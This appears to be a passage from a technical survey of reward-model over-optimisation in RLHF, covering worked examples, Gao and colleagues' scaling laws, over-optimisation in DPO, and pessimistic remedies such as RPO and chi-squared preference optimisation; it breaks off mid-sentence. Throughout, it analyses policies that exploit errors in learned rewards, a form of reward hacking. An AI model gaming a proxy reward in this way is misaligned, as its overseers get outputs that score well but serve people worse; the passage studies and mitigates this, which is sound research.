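Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between y₁ and y₂, which differ only in the second feature. With a large enough n, these comparisons determine that feature's weight, 0.1, to any desired precision. The remaining comparison is the only evidence about the first feature's weight, because it is between y₂ and y₃, which differ only in that feature.

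y₃ is the better answer, but under the Bradley–Terry model y₂ wins this comparison with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If y₂ wins, only the limit on the weights' length keeps the estimate of the first weight finite. For large n, the estimate is about +1.36, while the true weight is −1. The last column of the table shows the resulting scores. A greedy policy, which always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward, then chooses y₁ and receives a true reward of −0.9 when it could have received 0.1.

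The loss is 1.0 with probability 0.27. If y₃ wins instead, the greedy policy chooses y₄ once n is large, and loses nothing. The average loss therefore tends to 0.27 as n grows. Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1, but their published proof covers only n above 500.

This result is consistent with the guarantee from the previous section, which bounds the error in a norm weighted by the data. Only one comparison in n tests the first weight, so its error of 2.36 is divided by √n in that norm and contributes 0.024 at n = 10,000. The greedy policy nevertheless chooses the answers that depend on that weight.

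The best answer, y₄, never appears in the data, but its reward is still well determined because y₄ differs from y₃ in exactly the way that y₁ differs from y₂. Whether an answer is well covered depends on its features and on what it is being compared with, so how often people have seen the answer itself can be a poor guide. A pessimistic policy avoids the trap by penalising y₁ and y₂ for resting on a single comparison, as a later section explains.

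This example is deliberately extreme. Nobody would collect 9,999 comparisons for one pair and only one for another, and repeating the second comparison 100 times would make the wrong estimate very unlikely. But a dataset spread over thousands of features will have only a few comparisons for some of them, and adding more data of the same kind may not change that soon.

### Training moves the policy away from its data

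Training also changes which answers the policy produces. The reward model is usually fitted to people's comparisons of answers from the reference policy or a similar model, but optimisation makes the policy produce different answers with higher scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a reward model's generalisation gap as the difference between its accuracy on these two distributions, and treats it as a case of covariate shift, in which a model is used on inputs distributed differently from those it was fitted to.

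With limited data, the shift does harm through the mechanisms above, since the new answers tend to have noisier scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that unlimited data need not help. If no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's judgements exactly, fitting gives more weight to the answers that are common in the data, and a different setting would fit the optimised policy's answers better. Extra comparisons from the reference policy only bring the estimate closer to the setting that best fits the reference policy's answers.

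As a simple example, let the true reward of an answer ℓ hundred words long be 2ℓ − ℓ²/3, which peaks at 300 words and returns to zero at 600. The reference policy writes between 50 and 200 words, and the reward model is linear in length. Fitted to unlimited comparisons of the reference policy's answers, the reward model is roughly r̂ = 1.2ℓ. It ranks every pair of those answers correctly, but it gives a 600-word answer a score of about 7 when the true reward is 0. Gao and colleagues use the same kind of example to explain what they call "extremal Goodhart", and mention that optimised policies in some of their other experiments wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) illustrates over-optimisation with another learned shortcut, in which the reward model gives high scores to answers containing apologies.

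This second problem depends on misspecification. If the reward model could represent the true reward exactly, fitting it to unlimited comparisons would recover that reward, because a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. The shift in the policy would then cause no lasting errors.

Ackermann and colleagues propose refitting the reward model as training proceeds, with each old comparison weighted by how much likelier its two answers have become:

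w = [π(y⁺ | x) π(y⁻ | x)] / [π_ref(y⁺ | x) π_ref(y⁻ | x)].

Reweighting the old comparisons needs no new labels. In tests on summarisation and chatbot answers, the refitted reward models led to better policies than standard RLHF with PPO or DPO. But the weights can become very large, and the paper's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight. For example, best-of-1,000 makes the top-scoring answers up to 1,000 times as likely as before, so a pair of them could have a weight of a million. Reweighting can make better use of the few old comparisons that resemble the new answers, but it adds no information about new answers that no old comparison resembles.

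The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, which normally come from the same source as the training pairs. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar answers, r̂ agrees with the true ranking on 83% of random pairs from the original policy, but on just over half of pairs in which each answer has won a best-of-1,000 selection. The linear model of length would score perfectly on the reference policy's answers. In the four-answer example with n = 10,000, a held-out set of 1,000 pairs collected in the same way has only about a 10% chance of including any comparison of y₂ with y₃.

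*From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts, and it recommends inspecting the answers with extreme rewards during training. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on the optimised policy's answers would require people to compare those answers, and to compare new ones whenever further training changed the policy.

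## How does over-optimisation depend on the amount of preference data?

Measuring over-optimisation requires many judgements of the optimised policy's answers, and human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, as the true reward r. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of a policy's answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10,000 pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

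One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy's score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts gave smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

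best-of-N: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are fitted constants and the starting policy scores zero. The constant a sets how fast optimisation pays off at first, and b how soon the gains turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to answers unlike the proxy's training data, and link the ordinary selection of noise to a.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and the gold score is d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles the peak score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs, for example from 2 nats (best-of-19) to 8 nats (best-of-8,100). The researchers chose this formula for the gold score after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxy reward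 models had a smaller b. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

### The first 2,000 comparisons

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. Extra training steps didn't make up for the lack of data. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and led to a much better gold score.

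Larger proxies didn't cross this threshold much sooner than small ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this similarity may be an artefact of their set-up, because it contradicts some other internal findings at OpenAI. They also found no simple law for data, because the constants a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy but less regularly with the number of comparisons. They found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more data.

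A developer can also collect new comparisons during training. Suppose they divide the total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new data before each. If a and b stay the same in every stage and the distances add up, the final gold score under reinforcement learning is b·d·log k higher than with a single stage. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but did not test it. The gain comes entirely from the b term, so the new reward models would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise. Each stage also needs its own comparisons, so the formula doesn't show whether dividing a fixed number of labels among stages would help.

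### The KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty was zero in most of these experiments. When Gao and colleagues varied it, a larger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point but did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. Stopping the unpenalised run early would have given the same gold score. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between r̂ and r.

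They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update. That limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers have since dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They consider this risky with learned rewards, and propose penalising the size of the policy gradient instead, to steer training away from sharp peaks in r̂. In their experiments, this produced better policies than a KL penalty.

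If the penalty mainly determines when the policy stops moving, the developer has to know how far the policy should move. It should be safe to let the policy move further when the reward model is fitted to more comparisons.

### A joint law for data and KL

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much further from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer in the pool admissible with probability p, so p measures how much prompts overlap. The data are n comparisons between answers from the pool, chosen without knowing their rewards or which prompt will come up. The reference policy ignores rewards and earns μ on average. A policy that uses the data may move at most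 K nats from it, and its average gain in true reward is then at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The two terms in the minimum have separate proofs. The one for K uses a general inequality: for any function f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the log of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Take f = t(r − μ) for some positive t. Rewards are normal under the reference policy, so the log term is at most t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

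gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This half does not depend on the data, so it would hold even for a policy chosen with every reward known.

The other half does not depend on K. The n comparisons contain at most 2n different answers, of which on average at most 2pn are admissible for the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward remains μ. The policy therefore cannot gain more than the expected maximum of about 2pn normal draws, which grows like σ√(2 log(2pn)). The 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an uncompared answer, which gains nothing. This limit applies to every method of fitting a reward model, whether or not the labels are noisy, because even perfect knowledge of the compared answers' rewards could not produce a larger expected gain.

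With p = 0.01, the data-limited ceiling rises slowly:

| Comparisons n | KL at which the data become the limit | Ceiling on the gain | Best-of-N with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 nats | 3.26σ | N ≈ 550 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.90σ | N ≈ 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.45σ | N ≈ 54,000 |

A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about 37%. Doubling the data from 10,000 comparisons raises it by only 6%.

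Aouad and colleagues also prove that a gain of this order is achievable. Comparing every pair among about √(2n) answers once reveals their full ranking. For large n and K, choosing the best admissible answer from that ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. With Bradley–Terry noise, ranking the answers by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough comparisons.

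Their advice is to let K grow like log(pn), since a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The warning about over-optimisation goes beyond the theorem, which puts a ceiling on the true reward but doesn't show that the reward declines. In their construction, r̂ is the expected reward given the data, and optimising it harder can never lower the expected true reward. A decline requires a worse estimate, such as the maximum-likelihood fits in the previous section. Nobody can measure p directly, but a tenfold error in it changes the recommended K by only 2.3 nats.

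### Testing the law with 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model from Nvidia's Nemotron family and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each, and split these into 300 pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two prompts, to 300,000, covering all of them. On 128 new prompts, they ran best-of-N up to N = 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any N.

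They then fitted four curves to these peaks, each a constant plus a multiple of some function of n. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the share of variance explained was:

| Function of n | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| √(log n) | 99.2% |
| log n | 99.0% |
| √n | 80.3% |
| n | 57.1% |

They also drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of the preferences. With these labels, log n fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log n) did (95.4% against 95.1%). With noiseless labels, √(log n) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better than log n did. Weighting the same sampled answers by exp(r̂/β) instead of using best-of-N hardly changed the results.

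This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish roughly logarithmically, at least in this set-up. The exact form remains uncertain because √(log n) is almost linear in log n over this range, and the fitted constant compensates for much of the remaining difference. There is also no sign of a threshold at 2,000 comparisons, which may mean that newer pretrained models need fewer comparisons before they start to improve.

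The experiment gives less support to the explanation for the law. In the theoretical model, an answer that wins its only comparison has an expected reward of μ + 0.56σ, and nothing distinguishes one such winner from another. With disjoint pairs like those in the experiment, the model therefore limits the gain to 0.56σ, however large n is. The test prompts were also new, so no proxy had been trained on comparisons of their answers. The proxies must have learned features that answers to different prompts share, and p is at best a crude substitute for that generalisation.

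The linear model in the second section assumes the opposite, that enough comparisons determine every weight and therefore the reward of every answer. With 4,096 features and a million well-matched comparisons, the typical error on compared pairs is about 0.13, so the data would hardly limit the gain on answers that those pairs cover. Real reward models presumably fall somewhere between a fixed list of features and a pool of unrelated answers, and whether the slow growth continues beyond 300,000 comparisons depends on where they fall.

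The fits also can't separate the value of more prompts from that of more labels per prompt, because every additional 300 comparisons came with a new prompt. They describe the height of the peak rather than the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't test the advice about K.

### Do normal rewards and gold models stand in for people?

The assumption of normal rewards seems to be the smaller problem. Aouad and colleagues found that the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts had a longer tail on the low side for every prompt. Very good answers are therefore probably rarer than the normal distribution implies, in which case the ceiling would still hold but be loose. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the √K limit holds for any sub-Gaussian rewards, meaning rewards whose tails are no heavier than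 a normal distribution's.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence without assuming any distribution. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, fell well short. A KL budget tuned on best-of-N is therefore unlikely to suit a policy trained with PPO.

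Heavy-tailed errors in r̂ would be more dangerous, because a policy could then reach a very high estimated reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso looked for such tails in two open reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one model's scores on random text were ambiguous.

A more important difference between a gold model and people is that the gold model always labels the same comparison the same way. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of labeller directly. The team collected 10,000 human comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and optimised a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO, best-of-N and a method that fine-tunes on best-of-N answers. As r̂ rose, people preferred the policy's answers to a competitor's more often at first, and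 then less often. This decline did not appear when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the final judgements, even though GPT-4 agreed with the human majority about as often as an individual person did.

The obvious difference was that human labels were less consistent than GPT-4's. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. The decline returned when Dubois and colleagues simulated 13 varied annotators and randomly reversed a quarter of the training labels, and the reversals alone seemed enough to produce it. If the original labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a quarter of them removes about three quarters of the information in a closely matched pair, so 10,000 such comparisons provide about as much information as 2,500 without reversals.

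Experiments with a consistent gold model therefore probably understate how soon over-optimisation begins for a given number of human labels. But consistency doesn't prevent over-optimisation, which occurred in Gao and colleagues' experiments even though their labeller was also perfectly consistent. Their proxies were much smaller and they optimised further, which may explain the difference. The noisy labels in Aouad and colleagues' experiment reproduce the randomness of human choices but not lasting disagreements between people, because they all come from one underlying reward.

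More data may not help with those disagreements. *WorldPM*, a 2025 study of how preference models improve with scale, found that models trained on larger datasets got steadily better at detecting deceptive features in answers, but their scores on subjective preferences showed no such trend.

A gold model can also be wrong. Best-of-30,000 sampling answered a riddle about holes and water with a description of how potholes damage vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that similarities between the proxies and the gold model might make the results unrepresentative.

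### The same rise and fall in DPO

DPO policies also get worse as they move away from the reference policy, even though DPO has no separate reward model to over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO (logistic loss) and two related methods, IPO (squared loss) and SLiC (hinge loss), each at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

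The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. It began to fall almost immediately for the smallest model, but hardly fell at all for the largest model trained with IPO. The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-N curve, a quadratic in √KL, fitted about as well as their reinforcement-learning curve, so the results don't show which of the two is better.

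With small values of β, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The remaining comparisons may still have contained useful information, but in DPO, training on each comparison can also move the policy further from the reference, so data and optimisation increase together. Stopping DPO that early leaves comparisons unused, whereas a developer with a separate reward model can fit it to all the comparisons and still stop optimising the policy early.

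Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to how little a finite dataset constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data consist of two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy has raised or lowered the probabilities of those two answers by the same factor. The policy can therefore minimise the loss by giving them half the probability each, or by moving nearly all of it to the third answer, which appears in no comparison.

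DPO's built-in KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that DPO's loss approximates a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference. Further away, the same term can push probability towards answers outside the data. They reweight each comparison by how much more likely its two answers have become, as in the reward-model correction of the previous section, and limit extreme weights. Their method reduced over-optimisation most when β was small.

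Choosing when to stop training is also difficult. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately DPO's implied reward classified preference pairs and how often the policy's summaries won. To find the best checkpoint, a developer would have to judge new summaries from each one.

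## What can be proved about policies that allow for the uncertainty?

In the four-answer example, the greedy policy fails because it trusts an estimate based on one comparison as much as an estimate based on thousands. Zhu and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimistic maximum likelihood, for the linear reward r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y). It has three steps:

1. Fit η̂ by maximum likelihood, then form a confidence set of every weight vector η′ that respects the length limit B and satisfies ‖η̂ − η′‖_(M + λI) ≤ f. The width f is the right-hand side of the estimation bound in the second section, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
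2. Score each policy by the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the set gives it, relative to a baseline with fixed features φ₀.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The confidence set is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions that the fewest comparisons test. Let v be the difference between the average features of a policy's answers and φ₀. Leaving aside the length limit, the policy's lowest value is

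v·η̂ − f √(vᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹v).

The first term is the ordinary estimate and the second is a penalty equal to the confidence width times the coverage multiplier from the second section. Two policies with the same estimated reward can therefore get very different scores, depending on how many comparisons support each estimate.

The proof that this works is short. Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward and J̲(π) for its lowest plausible value, both relative to the baseline. Let π̂ be the chosen policy and π* any policy we would like to match. Then

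J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J̲(π*)] + [J̲(π*) − J̲(π̂)] + [J̲(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest J̲. The third is at most zero whenever the true weights lie in the confidence set, because a lowest plausible value cannot then exceed the true one. Only the first bracket remains, which is the amount by which pessimism undervalues π*, and it gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f √(v*ᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹v*),

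where v* is v for the policy π*. With a suitably small λ, f shrinks like √(d/n). For a greedy policy, the same decomposition has r̂ in place of the lowest value, and the third bracket becomes the amount by which r̂ overrates the chosen policy. Nothing keeps that below zero, and optimisation tends to make it large.

No method can improve much on this rate. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the coverage multiplier of the best policy can be as large as Λ, every method has a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem. In their construction, each prompt has one doubtful answer that is slightly better or slightly worse than the alternative, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons include it. With Λ = 10 and 1,000 comparisons per prompt, only 20 include the doubtful answer. The standard error of its reward is then about 0.45, so a much smaller difference can't be detected. The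 upper and lower bounds match in n, d and Λ. The factor 1/γ, which can be very large, appears only in the upper bound and may not be necessary.

### Escaping the trap, with the right baseline

Take the four-answer example after the unlucky comparison, with y₃ as the baseline. One comparison says little about the first feature's weight. Even if that weight were −1.46, the lowest value that the length limit allows, y₂ would have won 19% of the time. A 95% confidence set therefore has to include it. For large n, the scores are:

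| Answer | True reward | Estimate | Lowest plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| y₂ | −1 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| y₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₄ | 0.1 | 0.1 | just under 0.1 |

The pessimistic policy chooses y₄, which is the best answer. With a smaller n, it might choose y₃ and lose 0.1, because the lowest plausible value of y₄ would still be negative. If the width comes from the large-sample formula, the policy typically switches from y₃ to y₄ at about 1,500 comparisons. With the theoretical width, which is much larger, the switch would take far more comparisons.

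The choice of baseline matters. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a lowest plausible reward has to be relative to something. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common feature vector in the data. In their example that is y₂, which appears in every comparison. Thousands of comparisons show that y₁ is better than y₂ by 0.1, while y₃ and y₄ could be worse than y₂ by more than 1. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses y₁ whichever way the single comparison goes and loses 1.0, while the greedy policy loses only 0.27 on average.

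This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the multiplier for y₄ relative to y₂ is about √n, which cancels the shrinking of f. Setting π* to the baseline makes the bound zero, so pessimism guarantees at least a policy no worse than the baseline. It therefore makes sense to choose a baseline that would be acceptable on its own, such as the reference policy's typical answers.

### Covering one good policy or all of them

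The bound for pessimism depends on how well the data cover π*, a single policy. To guarantee anything for greedy optimisation, the data have to cover every policy that the optimiser might choose. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage without assuming linear rewards. If both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy, the coefficient is

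C(π) = E[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

averaged over prompts and over π's own answers. For a policy that always gives the same answer π(x) to a prompt, this is E[1/π_ref(π(x) | x)].

The coefficient C(π) limits how far errors can grow when the policy changes. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in reward differences between the reference policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error for π's answers, relative to the average error for the reference policy's answers, is at most ε√C(π). If ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.14 for a policy with C = 2 and 4.5 for a policy with C = 2,000.

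Huang and colleagues give an example with both extremes. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons for one prompt. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time and two rare answers, P and Q, each once in 2,000 times. Its remaining answers are worthless. The safe answer has a true reward of 0.5, P has 1 and Q has 0. The reward model can represent only these true rewards and one alternative, in which the rewards of P and Q are swapped. A policy that always gives the safe answer has a coefficient of 2, and one that always gives Q has a coefficient of 2,000.

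About 13.5% of the time, neither P nor Q appears in any comparison. The two candidate reward functions then fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one, in which case a greedy policy would give Q and earn nothing. No method could identify P as the best answer from these data, but one that allows for the uncertainty could still choose the safe answer and earn 0.5.

Coefficients of this kind can be extremely large for long answers. If the reference policy gives each of an answer's 200 tokens a probability of one half, a policy that always gives that answer has a coefficient of about 10⁶⁰. Policies that spread their probability across answers are much easier to cover. Choosing the best of N answers by true reward has a coefficient of N²/(2N − 1), or about 50 for N = 100, so matching this policy is a more realistic goal. The coefficient also doesn't account for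 features that answers share, such as those that determine y₄'s reward in the four-answer example.

### An adversary that becomes a supervised loss

Searching a confidence set for the worst reward function is impractical with a neural network. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the set with a price. They choose the policy π that maximises

min over r of { α [ E(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + ℒ(r) },

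where y comes from π, y′ comes from a baseline policy, ℒ(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, and α sets the degree of pessimism. The minimisation looks for a reward function that rates the policy's answers low, but it pays through ℒ for contradicting the comparisons. Where the data are thin, the price is small and the reward can fall a long way.

This still requires a search for the worst reward function for every policy. Liu and colleagues remove it by reversing the order, so that the reward function comes first and the policy is the best response to it. The first section gave that best response, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, and its value is the average of β log Z(x). The problem is now to minimise

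α E[β log Z(x) − r(x, y′)] + ℒ(r).

Substituting r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, as in DPO, makes the two log Z terms cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains is

αβ E[−log π(y′ | x)] + the DPO loss.

The first term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's answers, which in their experiments are the preferred answers in the dataset. Other researchers had already added similar terms to preference losses. Liu and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for doing so and called their method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

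They illustrate the supervised term's effect with three answers and one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. As in the previous section's example, minimising the DPO loss can leave probability on the third answer, which appears in no comparison. The supervised term prevents this by moving all the probability to the first answer. Changing β would not do this, because for each comparison β changes the size of DPO's gradient but not its direction.

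Liu and colleagues prove that the policy from the original max–min problem loses at most

[ (√6/4)(1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) ι + KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ] / √n

relative to any policy π*. Rewards lie between 0 and R, ι grows with the complexity of the reward model, and C measures how much larger the errors on π*'s answers can be than those on the data. Coverage of other policies does not enter.

The guarantee carries over to RPO only if reversing the order leaves the solution unchanged. A sufficient condition is that the average of any two candidate reward functions is also a candidate. This holds for linear rewards but generally not for neural networks of a fixed size, and Huang and colleagues prove that the difference can matter. In their example with P and Q, both candidates fit the data equally well, and the supervised term doesn't distinguish them because the reference policy gives P and Q the same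 probability. RPO may therefore choose the wrong candidate and favour Q. In the original order, the policy has to do well under both candidates, so it favours the safe answer. Adding the average of the two candidates would also prevent this error in RPO, since that average gives P and Q a reward of 0.5 each, no more than the safe answer gets.

The counterexample uses a reward model with only two possible settings, whereas a neural network could probably come close to the average. It therefore leaves large models without a proof, but it does not show that the supervised loss fails on them. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Liu and colleagues found that RPO did better than DPO on the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0.

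### Is the KL penalty too weak?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty can replace pessimism because it keeps the policy close to the data. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty grows too slowly for this. In their example, r̂ wrongly gives Q a reward of 1 and the safe answer 0.5. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty for always giving Q is 0.05 × log 2,000 = 0.38, which leaves a score of 0.62. This is higher than the safe answer's score of 0.47 after its own penalty.

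They propose a penalty of βC(π) instead, which is equivalent to penalising the chi-squared divergence. Always giving Q then costs 100, and always giving the safe answer costs 0.1. This penalty grows fast enough to offset the possible error, since r̂ can overrate a policy by at most about ε√C(π), and

ε√C(π) − βC(π) ≤ ε²/(4β)

for every policy, however poorly the data cover it. A penalty that grows like log C(π) has no such limit.

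Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), makes a small change to DPO. With ρ = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), it replaces each log ρ in the DPO loss with ρ + log ρ, and clips the resulting reward differences. The ρ term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty and the log ρ term to a KL penalty. Without the KL penalty, the best policy could give some answers zero probability, and the reward could no longer be recovered from the policy as DPO requires. When rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.05, a KL penalty alone lets an answer become up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as under π_ref. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this limit to the order of 1 + 1/β = 21.

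Solving for the optimal policies in the example, with the wrong r̂, gives:

| Penalty | β | Safe answer | Q | True reward lost against the safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.145 | 94% | 3% | 0.030 |
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0.48 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.145 | 87% | 0.2% | 0.063 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.05 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.003 |

Even at its best β, about 0.145, the KL penalty loses ten times as much as the mixed penalty does at β = 0.05. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty cuts the safe answer's probability from 50% to 4%, even though the safe answer is common in the data. Researchers have seen DPO similarly lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers.

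More data help the KL penalty surprisingly little. In this family of examples, Q becomes more likely than the safe answer once β falls below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.036 for a million. Keeping β above this threshold makes the policy respond weakly to small but real differences in quality. Huang and colleagues add a second prompt to exploit this weakness, and prove that no choice of β makes the loss shrink faster than about 1/log n. The loss of χPO shrinks faster, like 1/√n.

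In general, they prove that χPO's loss relative to any π* is at most of order

V e^(2R) √( C(π*) log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the reward differences that those policies imply. This requires a β suited to C(π*), and they don't know how to choose it from data. A default β proportional to 1/√n gives a weaker bound, with C(π*) in place of its square root.

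Huang and colleagues also compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, starting from a 1-billion-parameter model and using GPT-4o as the judge. These were the win rates against a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference is well within the noise. χPO's advantage is that a bad setting does much less damage, which is valuable when good settings are hard to find. These results don't show that χPO can reach a better policy than well-tuned DPO. Part of the advantage may come simply from stronger regularisation, because at the same β the χPO policy stayed much closer to the reference policy.

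### When the plain estimate is enough

A result from October 2025 seems to point the other way. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, fit r̂ by maximum likelihood and use the policy π_ref exp(r̂/β)/Z, with no further allowance for uncertainty. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that this policy comes within ε of the best possible value, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

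n ≥ (6/β) e^(2/β + 1) C_ref log(|ℛ|/δ) / ε.

Here ε is the permitted shortfall, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C_ref measures how well the data cover pairs of answers from the reference policy. The required n grows like 1/ε, whereas the bounds above for pessimism imply that it grows like 1/ε². Earlier researchers had reached the 1/ε rate with pessimistic methods, but it is surprising that the plain estimate matches it.

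The rate is faster because Wu and colleagues score a policy by its true reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref), while the other three papers use the true reward alone. By the rewriting in the first section, a policy's shortfall on the penalised score is exactly β times its KL divergence from the best policy for that score. This shortfall is nearly flat around the best policy. Suppose two answers are equally good and β = 1. An error of 0.1 in the estimated difference between their rewards moves the probability of one from 50% to 52.5%, giving a shortfall of about 0.00125, and halving the error divides the shortfall by four. When only the true reward counts and the policy simply picks the highest score, the loss can be proportional to the error.

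Their coverage assumption concerns only the reference policy, but the KL penalty keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference policy's, so data that cover the reference policy also cover all the candidates to some degree. Greedy optimisation still needs coverage of every policy it might choose. The penalty provides this coverage but introduces a factor of e^(2/β) into the bound. The full factor in front of C_ref is about 120 at β = 1, 1,800 at β = 0.5 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. The theorem also gives no guarantee in the four-answer example if the reference policy ever gives y₄, because y₄ appears in no comparison and C_ref is therefore infinite.

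To compare the results directly, we can convert this one into a guarantee about true reward. Relative to any π*, the greedy policy loses at most

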